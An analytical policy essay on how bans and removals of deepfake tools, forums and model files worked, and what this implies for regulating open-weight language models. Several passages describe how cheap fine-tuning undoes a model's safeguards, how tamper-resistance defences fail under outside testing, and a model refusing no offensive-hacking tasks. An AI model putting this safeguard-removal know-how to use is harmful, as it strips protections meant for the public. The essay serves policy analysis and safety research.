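That finding applies to an early stage, when the American ban on publishing was the only law in the table in force. Medeiros and colleagues point out that only the people who posted images and the platforms that hosted them were responsible under US law. Someone who trained adapters or explained how to use them could reasonably conclude that the Take It Down Act didn't apply to them. Like other studies of forum posts, this one would also have missed anyone who had left for fear of the law.

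The 4chan study is still a bad sign for the publication offence, because people kept posting sexual deepfakes after doing so became a federal crime. The thread existed to make and share them. About 119,000 of the posts in the study contained pictures or videos, though many of these may not have been sexual deepfakes. Most posters were anonymous and probably thought that nobody would look for them.

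MrDeepFakes allowed videos only of celebrities, whom it defined partly by their number of followers. The site did little to enforce its own rule, so uploaders ignored it. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 fell far short of the requirements, including 29 with no online presence.

The same study suggests that enforcement against a few people could help. It found 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most with few followers, in more than 300 videos, all uploaded by two users. Prosecuting those two would probably have spared many of the women further videos.

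Bans on tools may deter companies more than they deter forum users. A nudifier company needs customers to find it and pay it, so it can't hide as well as an anonymous person on 4chan. If the UK ban works, visits to nudifiers from Britain should have fallen after June 2026 compared with visits from similar countries without a ban. No one seems to have published such a comparison yet, and the EU ban is only days old.

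### Free expression and research

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that the Take It Down Act would lead platforms to delete lawful material. The Act does give platforms an incentive to do so. They are safe from liability if they wrongly remove a picture in good faith but risk a fine if they wrongly leave it up, and the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting its removal. Its criminal offence exempts matters of public concern, but its removal rules don't.

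The Act's defenders can answer that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that an intimate image can spread widely while a platform hesitates. This is convincing for pictures of private people, because temporarily removing a lawful nude does much less harm than leaving up an abusive one. It is less convincing for news reports involving politicians, where a false complaint could hide something voters ought to see.

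Bans on tools may also lead developers to avoid nudity altogether, as Stability did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. EU lawmakers tried to prevent this by limiting their ban to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban allows cartoons, invented people, medical images and programs for trying on clothes, provided that they don't produce such images. Developers may still filter too much, since a strict filter is cheaper than a legal dispute over what "reasonable and adequate" means.

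Bans on undressing tools concern researchers, who have to run a tool to find out whether it undresses people. The EU ban should leave room for audits like the one by AI Forensics, which used a picture of a woman who did not exist. For child abuse material, the regulation also recognises testing as a legitimate use where national law permits it.

The UK's nudifier offence has defences for preventing crime and for the work of the security services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none specifically for academic research. A researcher can keep and study an existing nudifier, since possession is legal. Possessing a generator of child abuse images, however, will become illegal once the stricter offence takes effect. An earlier UK government factsheet described a power for ministers to let chosen organisations hold these models for testing. Without such permission, a researcher who downloads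 a suspicious fine-tune to find out what it does could be committing the offence, unless they can prove they did it to prevent or investigate crime.

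## What the bans changed and what they did not

The laws against undressing tools are too new to judge, so the evidence on whether bans work comes mostly from older cases where companies removed forums, files or services. The table compares nine of these cases. A replacement is anything that let people carry on, such as a new forum, a workaround or a copy of the file. "Unknown" means nobody seems to have published a measurement.

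| Banned or withdrawn | Who acted | Time public before | Time until a replacement | Measured change in activity | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/deepfakes | Reddit, February 2018 | About eight weeks | Eight days | New forum's monthly posts at 9.5% of the old peak in 2020–21 | Face-swap programs kept improving |
| DeepNude | Its maker, June 2019 | Four days | Four days or less | Unknown | Programmers fixed bugs and removed the watermark |
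| Free deepfake training on Colab | Google, May 2022 | At least three years | About a month | Unknown | Newer programs needed no training for each person |
| LLaMA | Meta, March 2023 | 17 days after the leak | No gap, since the torrent stayed up | Unknown | Meta released Llama 2 |
| DeepFaceLab's repository | GitHub, August 2024 | Several years | Probably no gap, since forks existed | Unknown | Work on the public version had already stopped |
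| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, August 2024 | 22 months | Nine days at most | One mirror had 40–60% of the official page's earlier downloads | Other developers released newer image models |
| Models of real people | Civitai, May 2025 | Up to two and a half years | Less than two months | Unknown | Unknown |
| MrDeepFakes | An unnamed supplier, May 2025 | Seven years | No single successor | Posts rose in three sections of other sites; total unknown | Image editors kept improving |
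| VibeVoice, largest version | Microsoft, September 2025 | Nine days | Same day | Unknown | Unknown |

Replacements appeared quickly in almost every case, but few people measured activity. This probably makes the bans look less effective than they were. One working link is enough to show that a file came back, but showing that fewer people use it requires counts from before and after the ban. Journalists also tend to write about tools that return. A small project that GitHub deleted and nobody uploaded again would get no coverage and would be missing from any comparison like this one.

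### Why copies survive

Popular files come back because many people hold copies. If n people hold a file and each has an independent chance p of re-uploading it, the chance that it returns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used for the chance of a LLaMA leak. If p is 0.001, or one in 1,000, that chance is 99.995% with 10,000 holders and about 5% with 50. Celebrity models on Civitai had an average of 433 downloads, which would give a chance of about 35% if each download went to a different person. An obscure file may therefore vanish from public sites for good, which matters most to people who are not famous.

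Even strong deterrence barely lowers the chance that someone will upload a popular file. If 10,000 people have the file, a new law would have to make each of them about 200 times less likely to upload it to cut that chance from 99.995% to 5%.

Holders do not decide independently. Suppose there is an even chance that a new law frightens everyone into keeping the file private, and an even chance that it frightens nobody and each holder has a 0.002 chance of uploading the file. The average chance per holder is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 holders uploads the file is now only 50%. Cooperation can instead make an upload more likely. The batch program that Civitai's archivists shared could save files that no member would have bothered to upload alone.

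The independence assumption also obscures how few people may be uploading the models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models, mostly adapters, whose descriptions advertised uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. One archive site listed 8,318 of them and linked to 3,820 of their files on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of this archive by acting against a few hundred accounts. But some of the collection is backed up, since two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files.

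Of the archived models, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. This percentage doesn't show how likely a removed model is to remain available, because it isn't a share of the models that Civitai removed. Most of the 997 were probably not models of real people, because Wang and colleagues put only 935 of all the models they studied in that category.

A surviving copy is also poor evidence that anyone uses the model. The formula gives the same 99.995% whether the re-uploaded file gets a million downloads or none, and someone who finds the file may lack the hardware or skill to run it.

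### Effects on copies, access and use

The bans mostly failed to reduce the number of copies. None is known to have removed a popular file from the public internet, and none could remove private copies. Civitai's ban came closest to succeeding, since about nine-tenths of the models it deleted were not in the archive on Hugging Face two months later.

The bans had a clearer effect on how easily people could find the software and models. DeepNude and Civitai's models of real people became harder for newcomers to find, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained almost as easy to find as before. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the Hugging Face repositories behind the archive site they studied had no description or an empty one. This hides the files from newcomers but also from moderators, and anyone who knows the archive site can search there instead.

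Search engines can cancel out much of this effect. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* quotes a letter complaining that searches for undressing apps quickly led to the apps and to lists of the best ones. Hiding one program does little good if a search for what it does still leads to a working alternative.

The best evidence on the number of users comes from forums, where bans seem to have reduced participation considerably. There is hardly any comparable evidence for tools. Sensity tracked one channel for sharing the Telegram bot's fake nudes, where the total rose from 993 images in October 2019 to 24,168 in July 2020. So withdrawing DeepNude did not prevent rapid growth a year later. But the channel opened after the withdrawal, so the figures can't show how many people would have used DeepNude if it had stayed on sale.

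Development seems to have continued much as before. Hawkins and colleagues think cheap fine-tuning was the main reason for the rapid increase in models of real people, and no website's rules could make fine-tuning expensive again. The developer of DeepFaceLab may have withheld a better method because of GitHub's rule, but others were already releasing programs that needed only one photograph.

Developers apparently stayed on Civitai after it tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people, and the archive site apparently copied their work. The number of new models on Civitai of the kind Wang and colleagues studied hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Of the models in their study that appeared on the archive site in April, 79% arrived on the 24th. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish,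 but so many arrivals in one day look more like a bulk import by the archive than thousands of separate decisions.

It is unknown whether the bans reduced harm to victims. A drop in casual users should reduce the number of victims, but a small number of committed users can make thousands of pictures, and they were the least likely to stop.

### Forums, services and files

A forum needs many people to keep taking part, whereas one person can put a removed file back online. Timmerman and colleagues found that 95% of the people who posted on r/deepfakes wrote no more than ten posts. Such people have little reason to follow a forum to a new address. The share on the new forum, MrDeepFakes, was similar at 93%, so it had attracted casual users of its own, though it had far fewer posts a month than r/deepfakes.

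A harassment forum that lost many of its service providers in 2022 shows the same difference between casual and committed members. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened to the forum during a public campaign to get technology companies to drop it. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, withdrew 12 days after the campaign began. Other protection services, a domain provider and several of the largest internet carriers also acted against the forum. It went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October, then came back.

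By the end of the year, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members. This is better evidence than the deepfake cases offer, because Vu and colleagues had records of the forum's previous ten years of activity. But their data stop in December 2022, so they can't show whether the casual users later returned. MrDeepFakes also seemed much reduced for three years before it grew.

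MrDeepFakes closed after losing one supplier, whereas the harassment forum survived the loss of many. The harassment forum's administrator controlled its content and worked hard to rebuild it. MrDeepFakes's operators said they had lost their data, and reporters were close to identifying at least one of them. Vu and colleagues conclude that going after suppliers one by one is unlikely to work unless the authorities can also stop or deter the people who maintain the site. Both cases fit that conclusion, although nobody knows which of these problems made MrDeepFakes close.

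Payment companies have the most influence over businesses. Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models when its card payments were at risk. The harassment forum lost Mastercard, Visa and PayPal in 2016 with no visible effect on its activity, presumably because members didn't need to pay to post. Even a business may find another way to get paid. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give the example of Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency after it lost its card processor. Civitai kept its ban anyway, perhaps because it hoped to get card payments back.

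Pressure on suppliers hardly affects people who already have a model's finished weights, because the weights keep working without income, members or maintenance. A nudifier website has to pay for servers and find new customers every month, which gives companies repeated chances to stop it. A downloadable program falls in between, because it may run for years without an update, but eventually somebody has to adapt it to new graphics cards and operating systems.

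Banning a file helps most before many people have downloaded it, but banning a service can still help years later.

### Did the bans work?

Bans may only move activity elsewhere, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded about the closure of MrDeepFakes. How quickly replacements appeared and the later growth of MrDeepFakes both support this reading. If people can always move to another site or download another copy, a ban mainly inconveniences them.

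The same history can support the opposite conclusion. A new forum opened within days of Reddit's ban, but most of the discussion did not resume there. People who had come across r/deepfakes through the news might never have looked for a site called MrDeepFakes.

The bans did not make the tools unavailable. The existence of a replacement is weak evidence that a ban failed, because the replacement may have a tenth of the activity or ten times as much. The only benefit supported by good evidence is that public discussion shrank, and most of that evidence comes from one forum.

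Reddit's ban probably caused some delay, but less than the three years that passed before MrDeepFakes became popular, because interest would have faded somewhat even without the ban. Civitai's ban and DeepNude's withdrawal probably kept out some newcomers, but we can only guess how many. Removing LLaMA and DeepFaceLab's code seems to have changed very little.

A delay has some value because it spares people who would have been victims in the meantime. It is more useful if governments use the time to prepare. The US Congress was slow to do so, making it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes only in 2025, seven years after Reddit's ban.

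### The missing evidence

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with what would have happened without a ban. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of the MrDeepFakes closure comes closest, but it makes that estimate only for other sites, not for MrDeepFakes or for all the sites combined. An outage also complicates its result for 4chan, which was offline from 14 to 25 April 2025. The site came back three days before the House vote that the study uses as the start of the event, and posting did not return to its earlier trend until about 19 May.

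The study also provides little evidence about the effect of enforcement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking deepfakes down, and American websites did not have to remove them on request until May 2026. The posts increased while there was little enforcement of the law. People who post deepfakes might behave differently once sites delete the pictures or prosecutors start to identify the posters.

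Companies could fill some of the gaps with records they may already have. Civitai could publish monthly downloads of models of real people up to the ban, and Hugging Face could publish the downloads of the re-uploaded copies. Google could publish how many people tried to train deepfakes on Colab before and after May 2022. These figures would replace several of the unknowns in the table, though they would not cover what people did on their own computers.

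A count of victims would be more useful still. The studies of these bans counted posts, files and downloads, which are poor substitutes. A video of a celebrity may get a million views, while a fake nude shared within one school may never appear on a public site. Researchers could survey people with the same questions every year in places with and without a ban, including when a picture was made and who shared it. The surveys would still miss people who never learn that a fake picture of them exists.

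## What carries over to open-weight models, fine-tunes and adapters

The bans on deepfake tools mostly affected websites, small programs and image models that run on a gaming computer. The current debate over open weights is mainly about language models, some of them about a thousand times larger, and about harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. How much of the evidence from these bans applies to language models depends on what it takes to run and replace a model, and on how many people would have to misuse it to do serious damage.

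### Adapters, fine-tunes and base models

| | LoRA adapter | Fine-tune | Large base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Often tens of megabytes | Same as its base model | More than a terabyte for the largest |
| Hardware needed to run it | Whatever the base model needs | Same as its base model | Many data-centre graphics cards for the largest |
| Number of holders | An average of 433 downloads for celebrity models on Civitai | Varies; GPT-4chan had more than 1,400 downloads | Millions of downloads a month for popular models |
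| Making it again | As few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes | Cheap if the base model and data are available | Hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models |
| Hash matching | Fails if someone retrains the adapter | Fails after any further training | Fails after compression or fine-tuning |

Adapters are the easiest of these files to copy and to replace, so deleting one stops only people who want a finished file.

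A full fine-tune can also cost very little to make. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps (small adjustments of the weights) of training against a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Deleting such a fine-tune achieves little while its base model is still available, unless the maker used training data that other people can't get.

Hardly anyone could remake a leading base model. A developer who doesn't release one keeps it out of reach until somebody steals the weights or trains a comparable model, so the decision to release matters much more for a base model than for an adapter. Once the weights are public, though, far more people usually have copies of a base model than of any adapter, and a ban is even less likely to remove every copy.

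Hash matching misses altered copies, so some researchers have developed statistical tests that estimate whether two sets of weights came from separate training runs. Casper and colleagues point out that using these tests to map every relationship between models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. But a host that wanted to exclude one banned model would only have to compare each new upload with that model. The tests still have trouble with models made by averaging several others and with new models trained to imitate an old one.

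### The memory a large model needs

Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A common data-centre graphics card has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the compressed weights would take 18 cards, and running the model would take more memory.

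An image adapter that corrects 200 matrices, at a quarter of a megabyte each, takes up about 50 megabytes. It also needs a base model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which adds only 5.5 gigabytes. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, the adapter would download in four seconds, while the compressed version of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours.

The size of the model would put off most hobbyists but barely hinder the people who worry governments most. Few private individuals own 18 data-centre graphics cards, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per card, that would cost $54 an hour.

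Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI from at most a year earlier (*Open-weight models*). A person who can't run Kimi K3 today may be able to run something equally capable in 2027.

### Harms from many users and harms from one

The number of deepfake victims depends heavily on how many people make deepfakes. A ban that halves the number of users would usually reduce the number of victims by less than half, because the people who give up are usually less active than those who stay. The reduction could still be substantial, because many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. The same probably applies to small-scale fraud and harassment with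 language models.

Reducing the number of users helps much less when a single user could cause a disaster. Suppose 100,000 people have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and five of them have the skill and the wish to do it. A ban that leaves 10,000 users would cut their number by 90%. But the five had more reason than anyone to keep a copy, so the danger may have hardly changed.

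An attacker with a copy of the model still needs materials, practical skill and enough time without being caught, and governments can act on those too. Wide distribution makes it more likely that somebody dangerous comes across the model. So limiting its reach has some value even against biological weapons, but a result that would count as a success against deepfakes, such as a 90% fall in use, could be a failure here.

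Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One criminal could use such an attack on many computers, but only until the update reached them. A delay of a few months is worth more if software companies use it to find and fix flaws.

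Safeguards inside open models do little to slow attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a nonprofit. The model refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses.

### How much does one more model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics of open weights should measure marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if people can find the same explanation with a search engine. They concluded that existing research was not enough to show how much open models added to most kinds of misuse. Two years later, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk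 open models add compared with closed ones.

For any single release, it makes sense to ask how much it adds to what people can already download. Stable Diffusion added a great deal in 2022 because nothing comparable was available, but an equally good image generator released now would add almost nothing.

Each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the last, each can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, but together they have made attackers' tools 63% more useful. A government that looked only at the marginal risk of each release might never find a reason to object.

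Kamachee and colleagues respond to a related argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", that safeguards on a new model are pointless once an unsafe one is public. They compare deepfakes with pirated films and music, which anyone determined can still find. They cite a study that concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increases legal sales by 11 to 14%.

That is useful evidence that inconvenience changes what people do, but we can't infer from it how many would-be makers of deepfakes would give up. Someone who can't find a pirated film can easily pay to watch it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and might keep searching. But a teenager acting on impulse may lose interest sooner than someone who wants to see a particular film.

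### Monitoring and the case for earlier control

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. Instead, officials would collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was reasonable given the thin evidence, but the government can't recall a public model's weights if the evidence of danger turns out to be an attack that used them.

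Monitoring works better if it starts with closed models. The most capable models are usually closed, and open ones reach a similar level some months later. If testers find that a closed model can help with a dangerous task, they have good reason to expect that an open model will soon be able to do the same, which gives governments a short warning.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews are useless unless the government can ban a model that fails. It quotes the usual objection from the reporter Tony Peng, that weights spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

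The record on deepfake tools partly supports both sides, since determined people did get copies and some casual users probably didn't. The comparison with guns has a weakness, because software and model files, unlike guns, can be copied quickly and in large numbers. A ban that takes effect before release avoids the copying problem because there are no public copies yet.

Several American proposals would give the government that power. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

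Anthropic, which develops Claude, circulated a draft law in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reported that the government could block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A sexual deepfake tool would not meet these conditions, however many people used it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

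A power to block launches matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because officials who approve a closed model by mistake can still order the company to switch it off later.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. This avoids treating a small translation model like one that can write cyberattacks. But there is no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, so the tiers would depend on tests that people still disagree about.

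Much of the industry opposes broader restrictions. In summer 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

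This is a stronger argument for cybersecurity than for deepfakes. A company can use an open model to find flaws in its own software, but a woman can't protect herself from a nudifier by having one too. Even in cybersecurity, defenders could often use a closed model instead, unless they can't send their code to another company or the closed model refuses to help.

Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company still wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. A rule requiring safeguards that no user can remove may differ from a ban mostly in name, since no developer currently knows how to make them.

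### Whose rules would matter?

The strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation. American law can't bind those laboratories, so an American ban on releasing weights would leave the best models available unless China did something similar.

Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July 2026 China was apparently considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. Stopping Chinese companies from publishing their best weights would probably do more to limit open models worldwide than any American rule now under discussion.

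The United States could also try to keep Chinese models out. Officials considered adding some Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that they had not done so by mid-October and describes narrower measures instead, including limits on what government agencies may buy.

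Supporters of open weights think an outright ban on Chinese models would backfire. An article from Brookings, another Washington research organisation, warns that such bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. As with most bans on deepfake tools, the files would also stay online, and anyone could download them from a foreign site. American companies would probably obey, so the ban would affect far more legitimate users than criminals.

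### Staged and gated release

In a staged release, a developer gives people more access over time and watches for misuse before publishing the weights. In a gated release, only approved applicants receive the weights. The LLaMA leak showed how easily gating fails once many people have the files. Running the model on the developer's own servers first is safer, because users never receive the weights and so cannot leak them.

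A trial period reveals only the problems a developer looks for. Stability AI tested Stable Diffusion with a limited group before releasing it in August 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the company had tested for sexual deepfakes. A trial also has to last long enough for people to build new tools around the model. DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a particular person's face from a few pictures, appeared the month after Stable Diffusion's release.

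Casper and colleagues read the technical reports on ten popular language models and several image and video generators, and found no mention of staged release. Some developers may have staged a release without saying so. Others had little reason to, since a delay gives competitors time to publish first. Kamachee and colleagues add that staged release is harder for universities and small companies, which may not be able to afford to run a model for the public.

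A developer could also let users run most of a model themselves but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that it could later withdraw access. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and sending data back and forth makes the model slower. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible step towards full release, and nobody yet knows how well it would protect the largest models.

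### Filtering the training data

The best real-world test of filtering is Stable Diffusion 2, whose developer, Stability AI, left most sexual pictures out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues believe that the company included them again in SDXL, released in July 2023. They counted the models on Civitai derived from each generation and compared the number tagged as sexual with the number of others.

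| Base model | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Kamachee and colleagues report a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, though they note that other changes to the models may have contributed. The number of sexual models fell from 37,075 to 186, a factor of about 200, but the last column shows that other models also fell by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop therefore came from people avoiding version 2 for every purpose.

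The filter may have caused part of that general decline, because the people who wanted sexual images had also built many of the tools that everyone used. Even so, we can learn little from this case about what would happen if a filtered model became popular. It suggests that a developer that loses users to its own unfiltered model may drop the filter.

Filtering training data may work better on scientific knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, several experiments greatly reduced what language models knew about biological threats by removing relevant documents from the training data, but an attempt to do this for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out an entire scientific field seems to have a longer-lasting effect than filtering out rude or harmful behaviour, which a model can quickly learn again.

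In one experiment, filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, so cost should not stop a large company from doing it. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a filtered model may be less useful to biologists and doctors. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper.

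### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. They often report that a defence survives thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers can usually undo it with less training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence under outside testing lasted only several hundred training steps. For image models, Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that kept a model from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 steps, though this result came from the method's own developers.

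Several hundred steps of fine-tuning would stop a person who has never trained a model, but not someone with a little experience and a rented graphics card. That person could then publish the altered version for everyone, as with the forks of the face-swap program Roop. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore works best when hosts also remove altered versions. Otherwise it delays casual users only until someone publishes a good altered version.

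None of the reports that Casper and colleagues read mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of harmful fine-tuning. Such a test is worth doing even without a good defence against tampering, because it shows what an attacker could turn the model into while the developer can still decide not to release it.

### Duties on hosts

Hosts largely decide which models a newcomer finds, and a legal duty to remove models could improve on what hosts have done voluntarily. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that Hugging Face left up some of the models rescued from Civitai for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

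In May 2026, they also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models made for sexual deepfakes, and found more than 29,000 models. Many of these may be harmless, since some of the words are common. A host that deleted every match would therefore remove a lot of legitimate work. It could test the suspicious ones first, much as Bouchaud and Faddoul tested image editors.

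Lawmakers also have to put duties on the right company. Slater observes that safety bills often assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards, but the developer of an open model can't control what happens after release. In California, open-source developers pointed out such mistakes, and lawmakers changed the bills without giving up their safety goals. It makes sense to require hosts to remove reported models within days and developers to test their models before release.

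For large language models, a host's decision has less effect on the most dangerous users, because a criminal group that can rent 18 graphics cards can also find a torrent of the model.

### Payments and computing power

Payment companies got Civitai to act within days, but their influence depends on what a business sells. A laboratory that gives its weights away may receive no payments for them. Pressure from payment companies would work better against businesses that sell access to modified models. It can also lead businesses to restrict more than the law requires. When Tensor.Art came under the same pressure as Civitai, it restricted pornography in general, including pictures that harmed nobody.

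Limits on computing power could matter more for large models than they did for deepfakes. Members of MrDeepFakes who lost free use of Google Colab could buy a graphics card. Hardly anyone can buy enough cards to run Kimi K3, so most people who use a model of that size rely on a company to run it. That company can filter requests and close accounts, even though anyone may download the weights.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends that policymakers pay more attention to such companies and abandon export controls that don't work. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work at the right points. Both consider trying to contain weights after they are published a poor use of effort.

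A company that rents out bare graphics cards can do less, because it may not know what its customers run on them. It could check who they are and report unusually large orders. But 18 cards is not a large order, and inspecting customers' work would expose private data. Attackers could also rent from a less careful company abroad. As models of a given ability get smaller, they will need fewer rented cards, and eventually none.

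### What restrictions cost legitimate users

A US order in June 2026 ended up cutting off people it didn't cover. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

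The order took effect so completely because these models were closed. It also gave customers a good reason to want open weights, since nobody can switch off a copy on a company's own computers. The free-market R Street Institute believes the episode helped Chinese developers of open models. That is plausible, though 18 days is a short time to see such an effect.

Nationality checks would change open models more fundamentally. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to verify who their users are, "destroying the core of open access". Researchers who study how models work, and hospitals that can't send patients' records to another company, would have to apply for permission or use something worse.

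Restrictions on image models affect artists and adults who make consensual sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues note that the abilities needed for consensual and nonconsensual images are nearly the same, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. US free-speech law may also limit what the government can restrict. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system protect free expression.

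These drawbacks are easier to justify for a narrow rule. Removing an adapter made to depict a real woman deprives almost nobody of anything valuable, whereas blocking a general language model affects everyone who would have used it. Blocking a general model would need a much larger benefit to justify it, which is why the American proposals concentrate on catastrophes.

### How long could a delay last?

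Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

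The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can train their models on material that resembles a public test.

These figures measure how long open models take to catch up when developers are mostly free to release them. They don't measure the extra delay a ban would cause, which depends on who would otherwise have released the next model and whether the ban applies to them.

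An American ban that covered only American developers would probably cause little delay, because the strongest open models have been Chinese. If China instead stopped its companies from releasing open models, people would be left with the best American one, and the delay would depend on how far behind it was. The delay could be longer if American developers rely on Chinese models to make their own. If both countries stopped releases, the delay could last until another country caught up or somebody leaked the weights.

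Even a three-month delay would help a browser company fix security flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. It would help deepfake victims much less, since capable image editors are already public. Preparing for a biological attack could mean stockpiling medicines and screening orders for dangerous DNA, which would probably take far longer than three months.
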